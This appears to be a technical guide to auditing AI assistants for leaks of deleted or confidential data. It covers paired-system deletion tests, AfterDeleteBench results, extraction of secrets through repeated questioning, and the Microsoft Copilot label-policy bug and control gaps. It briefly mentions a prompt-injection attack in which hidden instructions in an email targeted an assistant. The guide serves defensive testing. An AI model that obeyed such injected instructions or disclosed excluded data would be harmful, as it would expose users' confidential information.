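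Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that nobody can weigh a clean result without a positive control, a run on a system known to have the problem. A copy of the assistant with a planted fault can serve as the control. If the test detects only 80% of the planted leaks, and real leaks are equally hard to detect, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n).

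For Liu's 10,000 clean histories, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, so at most about three in 10,000 histories from the same generator would put a forbidden item into any of their contexts. Dividing 3 by the 200,000 contexts, which gives 0.0015%, would be valid only if the contexts were independent. The 20 contexts from each history, ten per store, share the same people, facts and admission code, so a bug triggered by some combination of permissions would probably affect several of them at once.

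Kaur describes a standard correction for related tests:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For Liu's contexts, n is 200,000 and m is 20.

| ρ | Effective number of tests | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
| 0.1 | 69,000 | 0.004% |
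| 0.5 | 19,000 | 0.016% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Kaur warns that using the corrected number this way is only an approximation. Liu's results also can't be used to estimate ρ, because every context was clean. Counting histories is the cautious choice.

The 0.03% bound applies only to histories from Liu's generator. If the generator never produced two people with the same name, for example, no number of its histories would reveal a bug in how the software tells such people apart. A company that wants a bound for its own assistant has to sample from its own users' requests.

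Repeating old tests doesn't tighten the bound. If the software behaves the same way every time, running the same 500 cases on 12 nights still amounts to 500 tests. Likewise, Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert as one trial if each probe depends on the answer to the previous one.

Random sampling can take many queries to find a leak with a specific cause. If a leak affects one query in 2,000 but occurs only when someone opens a document by its identifier, a single test of that path may find it. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a single run of a well-aimed procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts. A tester should therefore test every known path directly and use random requests to look for causes she hasn't thought of.

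### When to run the tests again

A clean result applies to the software and data that the tester examined. At least five kinds of change call for a new run:

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Chunks lose their labels, or a rebuild restores deleted items | Comparison of implementations, including restored items |
| Ranker | A model reads candidates before the filter, or forbidden items take slots | Paired contexts, with a record of every model call |
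| Memory library | The library keeps new copies or assigns merged notes the wrong audience | Transformations and deliberate faults |
| New data source | Items arrive without labels or with unknown account names | Cases that should fail closed |
| New product surface, such as a mobile app or email add-in | The feature assembles its context by an unchecked path | All four tests, through the new feature |

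A new library version can cause any of these problems even when the company's own code hasn't changed, so the tests should also run after automatic updates.

After a change, the tester can replay a fixed set of requests on the old and new versions and list every item that enters a context only in the new one. A person then decides whether each item belongs there. The list won't include leaks that were already present in the old version. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) takes a similar approach to changes in access settings. It uses the application itself to find changes with a large effect, so administrators don't have to write down the correct result of every request.

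Disselkoen and colleagues run random tests on the supported versions of Cedar every day, spending six hours on each kind of test. They also save a small set of the generated inputs and run it while developing new features, which has caught bugs before the daily run. An assistant's developers could similarly run a saved set after every code change and new random cases each night. 6,000 searches would take about 80 minutes at about 0.8 seconds each, the median for Liu's slower store.

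## Testing from outside when the context cannot be read

A customer who rents an assistant from another company usually can't read the contexts it assembles, and an outside auditor may not be able to either. Both can still give the assistant a secret, delete it and then ask for it. If the assistant repeats the secret, some copy survived the deletion, provided the tester can rule out that the model guessed it, learned it in training or found it in another document. The secret may still be in the context even if the assistant doesn't repeat it.

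### A matched system that never had the secret

In a paired-world test, the tester sets up two systems with the same background documents, settings and questions. The exposed system receives a secret, has time to build summaries and memories from it, and then gets a request to delete it. The control system receives a harmless message instead and goes through the same steps. The tester then asks both systems for the secret and repeats this with N different secrets:

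difference in recovery = (secrets recovered from exposed systems − secrets recovered from control systems) / N

Guesses and facts learned in training should be about equally common in both systems, so the tester can attribute the difference to the exposure.

The secret should be random, so that the chance of guessing it is known. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, address a related problem, how to prove that a developer trained a model on someone's data. They argue that this accusation needs a known false-positive rate, meaning the chance of making it when it is untrue. One of their solutions is to add a random identifier, such as a nine-digit number, to the data. If the number never reached the system, each guess has a one in a billion chance of matching it.

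This calculation doesn't work for ordinary facts because they also appear elsewhere. A model that had never trained on the text of the Harry Potter books would still be able to produce Harry's name from reviews and fan sites. Similarly, an assistant may find a deleted supplier price in an invoice that was not meant to be deleted.

### What AfterDeleteBench found

Saleh and colleagues used the paired design in AfterDeleteBench (October 2026). Each case has an invented user with a secret code. The assistant's memory holds individual records and a summary that copies them word for word. The software deletes the record with the code but leaves the summary. It then sends the model everything left in memory, along with one direct question, "What is my…?", with the name of the code filled in.

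With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, this question recovered 136 of 200 codes (68%) on the main test set and 128 of 200 (64%) on a second set with new kinds of codes and new wording. The controls recovered 0 of 200 on each set. The exposed assistant also recovered nothing when the memory contained only individual records and no summary, so the summary was the source of the leak.

The averages combine very different results:

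| How the memory held the code | Recovered, main set | Recovered, second set |
|---|---|---|
| In one record | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| In several records that repeated it | 38 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| In one record, with related clues in others | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| In parts, across separate records | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A separate experiment showed that splitting a secret does not protect it, although the last row might suggest that it does. Each code consisted of a region, a word and a number. The memory stored these as three labelled entries, never as a complete code, and the rule for joining them was public. Exposed systems still had recovery rates of 62% to 99% across Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3, while control systems recovered nothing. When the software left out the number, no model recovered a whole code, but 69 to 104 of 104 replies still contained the region, depending on the model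 and test set. A tester who counted only complete codes would have missed these partial leaks.

With complete records, lineage closure reduced recovery to zero in every setting where ordinary deletion had left the code recoverable.

Asking more questions helped only a little. The best strategies, which could ask up to ten questions, recovered 73.5% of the codes on one set and 74.5% on the other. A fixed script did as well as programs trained to choose the next question. Across all strategies, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question and none after the second. But every strategy chose from the same seven questions, so a tester who came up with different ones might do better.

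Asking for a secret can also create a new copy of it. In one experiment, the software let Qwen save the code it had just recovered. Qwen then returned the code in a new session in 76 of 76 cases on the main set, compared with 64 of 76 without saving. The other two models showed no consistent effect. A filter that blocked the exact code prevented the new copy but left the old summary in place. A tester should therefore give the most weight to the first answer from an account, because later answers may come from copies that the test created.

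The percentages don't predict how often a commercial assistant would leak. The models were small, and the secrets were artificial codes, which are easier to score than opinions or plans. A summary that copies text verbatim also preserves more than one that leaves out details. In most tests the model received the whole remaining memory, but recovery was still 66.5% and 59.5% when a search selected only half of the entries.

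Saleh and colleagues also did not compare their results with those of an assistant that still had the secret. Qwen failed to return 32% of the codes on the main set, and without that comparison nobody can tell how many of those it would have missed even before the deletion.

### A score of zero with the secret in the replies

In one part of AfterDeleteBench, Mistral and Phi-3 each had an official recovery score of 0 out of 104, but 77 of Mistral's raw replies and 78 of Phi-3's contained the secret code.

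The cause was a mismatch between the instructions and the scoring program. The instructions required the model to put its answer in an inner block of a structured reply, but the program checked only the outer level, so a reply that followed the instructions exactly could still count as a failure to recover the code. After Saleh and colleagues changed the instructions to match the program, the official scores rose to 75 for Mistral and 78 for Phi-3.

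The mismatch could also reverse a comparison. With matching instructions, letting Qwen save the recovered code increased its later recall from 64 to 76 out of 76 cases. With the old instructions, letting it save the code lowered the official score from 72 to 55, although all 76 replies contained the code in both conditions. Someone who saw only the official scores might have concluded that saving a secret makes it harder to recall.

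Saleh and colleagues also recorded zeros for Mistral and Phi-3 in an earlier run but didn't keep the raw replies. They draw no conclusion from those zeros because nobody can check whether the replies contained the codes.

Testers should therefore keep every raw reply and search all of it for the secret and its parts. For a commercial product, this includes citations, file names, link addresses and any documents the assistant creates. Testers should count refusals, empty replies and replies that the scoring program can't read separately, because counting them as "no leak" hides faults like this one. As with a marker search, they should first test the scoring program on replies that contain a secret in different places.

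### Why a refusal or a silent answer proves little

A model's refusal to answer a question doesn't show whether the data is in its context. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put secret numbers in the contexts of eight commercial models and told the models to protect them. The models refused all 160 direct requests, but most of the models' answers to harmless requests varied with the secret enough to reveal information about it.

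A reviewer who only looks for the secret in the text can miss this influence. In one test, an AI judge searched one model's replies for signs of particular personal memories and detected only 8% of those in the context. That test used a single user profile. The size of the effect also varies between models, since two of the eight leaked nothing measurable about secret numbers of four or more digits.

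The withdrawn preference that Yao and colleagues tested similarly changed the assistant's choices without appearing in its answers. A tester can look for such effects by asking for a choice instead of a fact. If the deleted file advised against one of two similar suppliers, the tester can compare how often the exposed and control systems choose that supplier.

A single answer can also miss a secret because many products vary their answers between attempts. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to forget certain texts. They asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Three of the models gave irrelevant answers when they always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 64 varied answers from each, all three gave the correct number, 669, at least once. The experiment tested for leaks of training data, but the same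 problem affects text in a context. If one answer in 50 reveals a secret, even 64 independent attempts will find it only 73% of the time.

Repetition also gives the model more chances to guess. Even a comparison model trained without the article produced 669, an unsurprising guess for a number that replaces 666. A control system and a long random secret help the tester distinguish such guesses from leaks.

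### Telling retrieved data from trained knowledge

If the deleted item is a real fact, the model may know it from training. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) separate what the model learned in training from what it retrieves by asking each question with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted but search on, and with the fact deleted and search off.

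| Fact present | Fact deleted, search on | Fact deleted, search off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Deletion worked for this question |
| Correct | Correct | Wrong | Another stored item supplied the answer |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | The model knows the answer from training |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The question can't detect a leak |

Across 12,228 tests, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with the search off. With the search on, the rate ranged from 0.7% to 13.6%, depending on the kind of database. The rate was highest for databases with several entries that led to the same answer. For example, after Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model still answered correctly from another entry that listed Washington, D.C., as the government's seat.

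Some results were much worse than those averages. In the database of countries with such extra entries, direct questions recovered 46% of the deleted facts. In three of the 12 databases that Raeesi and Roed built, the model answered at most about 1% of questions correctly before deletion. Its low scores on those three after deletion are therefore not evidence that deletion worked, but they pull down the averages.

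The 0.11% also doesn't apply to ordinary assistants, because the model had only 382 million parameters and its developers had trained it to look facts up instead of memorising them. Most models memorise many public facts, so a tester would see far more correct answers with the search off.

A commercial product may not let the tester turn off every source. The tester may be able to send the question directly to the underlying model without any documents, though different instructions could change the answer. If the tester invents the fact after the model's release, this comparison isn't needed to rule out training as the source of the answer.

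Even then, other documents may contain the same fact. *Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) examines how document owners can tell whether a company's search collection includes their work. Its experiments used fictional articles, so the models couldn't know the contents from training. One simple test was to ask a question that only one document should answer. This worked well when each fact appeared in one article but became very unreliable when four articles shared the same facts.

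Their alternative is to watermark the documents in advance. A language model rewrites each document and slightly favours a secret set of "green" tokens. The owner later asks the assistant questions about the documents and counts the green tokens in all the answers together:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the total number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The score z measures how far g lies above the number expected by chance. Suppose γ is 25% and the owner collects 100 answers of 400 tokens each. If 26% of the tokens are green, z is 4.6, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. The method can therefore detect documents that no single answer reveals. But it needs preparation before anyone stores the documents, and the answers must keep some of the documents' wording, so it probably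 wouldn't detect a budget calculated from a deleted price.

### A test plan for a product with a hidden context

Suppose a vendor claims that 24 hours after a customer deletes a file, neither the file nor anything made from it will affect the assistant's answers. The customer can test this claim with 100 invented files and three accounts for each:

| Account | What it receives | What happens before the questions |
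|---|---|---|
| Deleted | The file with the secrets | The tester deletes the file |
| Never exposed | A harmless file of similar length | The tester deletes the file |
| Retained | The file with the secrets | The file stays |

The retained account, a comparison that AfterDeleteBench lacked, shows whether the questions can draw out a secret that the assistant certainly still has.

1. Write each file about a different invented depot. Include a random nine-digit reference number and a random unit price between €10.00 and €99.99. The harmless file gives the depot's opening hours instead.
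2. Use the three accounts in the same way for several days. Ask for summaries and comparisons, so that the product has a chance to create memories and cached answers.
3. Delete the files by name, without repeating their contents in the request. If the vendor's claim excludes old conversations, delete those too. Then wait 24 hours.
4. Ask for the reference number, the unit price, the budget for 2,000 units, and anything else the assistant knows about the depot. Ask each question in five new conversations, and never include a secret in the question.
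5. Save the complete replies. Search them for the reference number, long parts of it, the price and the total for 2,000 units. Someone who doesn't know which account produced which reply should also read a sample.

The deleted accounts produce 20 replies each, or 2,000 in all. If each reply contains one guess at the reference number, the chance that any guess matches by luck is about two in a million. The price has only 9,000 possible values, so the 1,000 replies about the price or the budget have about a 10% chance of producing at least one lucky match, and about a 0.6% chance of producing lucky matches in two or more accounts. The customer can therefore treat a single matching reference number as proof of a leak, but should require price matches from at least two accounts.

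The customer should fix the decision rule before asking any questions and apply it in this order:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 80 of the 100 retained accounts return the reference number | The test is too weak. Improve the questions and start again with new files |
| A never-exposed account returns the reference number | Data has crossed between accounts, or the tester has mixed up the records. Find the cause first |
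| At least one deleted account returns the reference number | The vendor's claim is false |
| At least two deleted accounts return the correct price or total | The vendor's claim is false, even if no reference number appears |
| One deleted account returns the correct price or total | Repeat the test with new files |
| A deleted account returns only part of the reference number | Read the reply and repeat the test if the match could be chance |
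| None of these | The test found no disclosure |

If no deleted account discloses anything and 90 of the 100 retained accounts return the reference number, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is 3/(0.9 × 100), or about 3.3% of such files. This assumes that the questions would reveal a surviving copy as easily as a retained file. That may be too optimistic, because a summary can keep the price but omit the reference number.

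The vendor claims that deleted files have no effect on the answers, and finding no matches supports only part of that claim. A deleted file could still influence which supplier the assistant recommends, even if none of these searches finds a match. To test for this, the customer could add advice against a particular supplier to each file and compare the recommendations from the deleted and never-exposed accounts.

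## Why leaks go unnoticed, and how to judge a report that finds none

On 21 January 2026, customers first reported a fault that let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise emails they had set policies to exclude, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The emails were in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. They had confidential labels, and a data loss prevention (DLP) policy should have kept them out of Copilot Chat. The inbox appears to have stayed protected, as TechRadar noted in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

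### The Copilot bug, CW1226324

Microsoft issued service advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and attributed the fault to a "code issue". Citing a log of the alerts, The Stack reports in *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* that Microsoft began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later, Microsoft added that the problem dated from 21 January. Few people outside the affected companies knew about it until the news site BleepingComputer reported it on 18 February, the date given by CPO Magazine. On 19 February Microsoft was still deploying the fix to the remaining systems and expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

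Microsoft told journalists that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This can be true even though the exclusion rule failed. Under Liu's admission rule, the emails passed the audience test because the user had written them, but the label policy should have made them fail the currency test. Copilot didn't enforce that policy in the two folders. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* draws the same distinction between the user's clearance and the assistant's permission to process the text.

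In its full statement, which ITPro also quotes in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft concedes that Copilot should have excluded the emails but claims that its data protection policies "remained intact". That may be true of the settings, which nobody had changed, but the policies didn't protect the emails because Copilot didn't enforce them.

The model had to read an email to summarise it, so each summary involved exposure. Each was also a disclosure, although to someone who could have opened the email herself. She could then have passed the summary on, for example by pasting it into a message to a client. The summary could also remain in a saved conversation after the bug was fixed, and Microsoft's statement doesn't mention removing saved conversations.

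Microsoft left several other questions open:

- **When the fault began.** The Stack points out that 21 January could be the date of a faulty update or only the date of the first complaints. If it is the date of the complaints, the fault could be older.
- **How many customers and emails it affected.** The statement gives no figures.
- **Where the text went.** Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether data left any organisation or crossed internal boundaries.
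- **Why testing missed it.** Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report that would explain whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change.

England's National Health Service (NHS) displayed the notice on a support dashboard for its staff. According to GMX, the NHS told the BBC that any emails Copilot processed would stay with the people who created them, and that nobody had exposed patient information. Those statements address whether other people saw the emails, but not whether the model read emails that a policy excluded.

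### Why such a leak is hard to notice

People tend to report software when it withholds something or gives a wrong answer. An employee who asks what she promised a supplier and gets an accurate summary of her own email has no reason to complain, and she may not remember that the email had a label. The customers who reported the fault in January must have compared an answer with the policy.

Copilot also gave no error message. When the policy works, the user sees a notice that organisational policy excluded some relevant content (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). The notice is missing when the policy fails, but a user who doesn't expect one won't look for it. A log of permission checks would look normal too, because the user is allowed to open the email.

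The leak could also go unnoticed because the policy worked in other folders. Suppose an administrator sends a labelled test email to a colleague, and the colleague asks Copilot about it. The colleague's copy is in the inbox, so Copilot excludes it and the test passes. If the administrator had asked from her own account, Copilot could have summarised the copy in Sent Items. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes this as an easy case to test, since confidential messages routinely end up in that folder.

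The blog's author ran a test of this kind with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. But the fix had reached the author's organisation by then. The advisory listed that organisation as affected, yet the author, who writes about Microsoft 365 professionally, learned of the problem only from a reader's comment. Running the same test daily in every mail folder would probably have revealed the fault on its first day.

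Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which an administrator could easily mistake for a complaint about poor summaries rather than a report of a leak.

### What Microsoft's controls cover

Besides the January bug, the label policy has documented gaps, and its coverage has changed several times. The table combines Microsoft's documentation from spring 2026 with reports up to November.

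| Route into Copilot | Does the policy exclude a labelled item? |
|---|---|
| Search in Copilot Chat | Yes |
| A file open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint | Yes, but not fully during the preview in 2025 |
| An Office file stored outside Microsoft's cloud | Yes, once the 2026 update has arrived |
| Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for longer tasks | Yes, by November 2026 |
| A file uploaded with a prompt | No |
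| A calendar invitation, or an email from before 2025 | No |
| The entry for an excluded item among the citations | No, it can still appear |

During the preview, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot refused to summarise a labelled document in the chat window but summarised it if the user opened the document and asked there. A tester who tried only the chat window would have reported no leak. In the finished version, Microsoft disables Copilot's skills in these programs while a labelled document is open.

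The update for files outside Microsoft's cloud lets Copilot get the label directly from the Office program. Copilot previously needed a cloud connection to do this, as Techzine explains in *Copilot krijgt minder toegang tot gevoelige Office-documenten*. Microsoft revised the rollout schedule in June, so the announcement alone doesn't show that a particular laptop has the update.

Microsoft (2026) still listed the extension to Cowork as in development in September. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), on the blog Information security and compliance, reports that it was in place by November. Purview is Microsoft's set of data protection tools. The blog advises security managers to document the upload gap as a known limitation.

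The upload gap undermines the policy in ordinary use. An employee who sees the notice that Copilot left something out might find the file herself and drag it into the prompt. The model can then read the file that the policy excluded from the search.

**Citations and titles.** Copilot's reply about Project Bunny confirmed that a matching item existed, as a citation would. The model may have received some information about that email, or ordinary software may have added the notice afterwards. An organisation that needs to keep titles out of the context has to include them in its exclusion rule and ask Microsoft how the citations work.

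*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) compares the DLP policy with other ways to block Copilot from using labelled files. One label setting blocks Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook but leaves the content available in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tests this setting in Word will see it work, even though the content is still available in Copilot Chat. A label can also encrypt the file without giving users the right to extract its text, which blocks summaries everywhere but also prevents people from copying from the file.

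Copilot can return some encrypted content. Microsoft states that Copilot won't return emails protected with S/MIME, a common email encryption standard. Copilot also can't access password-protected documents unless the user has already opened them in the same program. But it can return items encrypted with a key the customer manages through Purview Customer Key, because other Microsoft 365 services can read them too.

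Microsoft supplies a default DLP policy for Copilot that checks users' prompts for sensitive information, such as card numbers. An administrator might mistake this for protection of confidential files. The policy also starts in simulation mode, so at first it only logs what it finds.

Since the summer of 2026, an administrator can have Copilot ignore email from outside the organisation. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes this as a preview feature that is off by default. The setting could have stopped the attack in which Bob's email carried hidden instructions for Alice's assistant, if Bob worked for another company. But it checks only the sender's domain, so if a colleague forwarded Bob's email, the hidden text would presumably get through.

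Asböck gives February 2027 as the date for general release. According to Microsoft's announcement, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2026), the rollout starts in late January.

A policy based on labels can't catch a confidential file that nobody has labelled, as IDM points out in *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview*. Microsoft plans a control for such files and emails in Cowork, with preview and general release both estimated for January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026). The control would exclude items already classified as sensitive, so a file that the classification missed would still get through. According to the description, excluded items would be kept out of Cowork's answers, but the model might still read them.

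### Six questions for a clean report

A report that finds no leaks may describe a system that works or a test that couldn't have found a leak. Six questions help a reader tell which:

1. **Which calls were recorded?** Answers alone can't rule out exposure, and a record of contexts has to include every model call. Even a list of conversations can be incomplete. Microsoft shows Cowork interactions in one Purview tool, activity explorer, but leaves them out of its "Apps and agents" dashboard and its AI observability page. An auditor who relied on the dashboard would find no Cowork activity to check.
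2. **Who assigned the labels?** Testers usually label their test files correctly. The real files have labels from employees, automatic rules or nobody, so the report needs a separate check on a sample of them.
3. **Which surfaces were tried?** The answer should name the apps, folders, file locations and types of account, and include uploads. The January bug shows that "email" is too broad a category.
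4. **Was a planted leak caught?** A Copilot customer can't put a fault into Microsoft's filter, but can leave one test account outside the policy and ask it the same questions. If that account's answers don't reveal the test secrets, the silence of the other accounts means little.
5. **Was the raw output kept?** Without it, nobody can check for a scoring fault like the one in AfterDeleteBench.
6. **What has changed since?** The software, the policy, the labels and the list of products in use can all change after a test. So can the documentation. Microsoft's spring page stated that administrators couldn't limit a Copilot policy to one region or department, but by November they could. A company-wide claim therefore needs evidence that the policy still applies to everyone.

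### An invented report on 600 questions

Suppose the IT department of a company with 300,000 files reports to the board on 7 December 2026: "We asked Copilot 600 questions about highly confidential material, and it revealed nothing. Copilot cannot read our highly confidential data." An appendix gives the details:

- The test ran in Copilot Chat from 12 to 16 October.
- The testers created 40 files in the company's cloud storage and 20 emails. Each contained a random nine-digit code, and the testers labelled them by hand.
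- A separate account sent the emails to five test users. These users then asked ten questions about each of the 60 items.
- Before switching the policy on, the users had asked one question about each item, and Copilot had returned the code for 51 of them.
- A script searched every answer for the code and saved only "found" or "not found".
- Of the company's files, 120,000 have no label. The department read a random sample of 200 of these and decided that 14 should have been labelled "Highly Confidential".
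- The company began using Cowork on 16 November.

| Question | What the report offers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | Answers in Copilot Chat | No evidence about exposure without disclosure |
| Labels | Applied by the testers | The test items don't represent the company's files |
| Surfaces | Cloud files and inboxes, through the chat | No evidence about Sent Items, Drafts, Office programs, uploads or Cowork |
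| Planted leak | 51 of 60 codes before the policy | The questions and the script can detect a leak |
| Raw output | Only the script's verdicts | Nobody can look for summaries that omit the code |
| Changes | Cowork, five weeks after the test began | The result doesn't cover a product now in use |

The comparison with the period before the policy is the best part of the report. Copilot returned most of the codes without the policy and none with it, so the policy clearly had an effect in the places the testers tried. But the 600 questions cover only 60 items, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. With a detection rate of 85%, the upper bound on the share of leaking items is about 6%, compared with 0.6% if all 600 questions had been independent. This bound applies only to items like the ones the testers made.

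The same test would have missed the January bug, because a separate account sent all the emails and the test users had them only in their inboxes. The department could have run all 600 questions on 1 February, while the bug was still active, and written the same report.

The unlabelled files are a more direct problem for the department's claim. If 14 of the 200 sampled files should have had the label, then an estimated 8,400 of all 120,000 should have too, with a range of about 5,000 to 14,000 given the sample size. These files have no label for the policy to match, so Copilot can read any that the person asking is allowed to open. The appendix therefore contradicts the report's conclusion, although no test question revealed a leak.

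The board should reject the claim that Copilot cannot read the company's highly confidential data. It can accept the narrower finding that, in mid-October, Copilot Chat did not repeat the codes from 60 labelled test items in cloud storage and inboxes.

The department's first task is to label the missing files. The difficulty is writing rules that recognise the right files, and a second random sample would show how many the rules missed. The number of files isn't an obstacle, because Microsoft is rolling out a limit of 500,000 automatically labelled files a day, according to Information security and compliance. Microsoft states that the policy doesn't scan uploads, so they don't need a test. The company has to decide whether to tell staff not to upload such files or to encrypt the most sensitive ones.

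The department could improve the test without making it larger by dividing 60 new items equally among cloud storage, inboxes, Sent Items, Drafts, open Office documents and Cowork. It should save the complete replies and ask the same questions from an account outside the policy. Ten items in each place are too few to find a rare fault, but they would almost certainly reveal one that affects every email in a folder.
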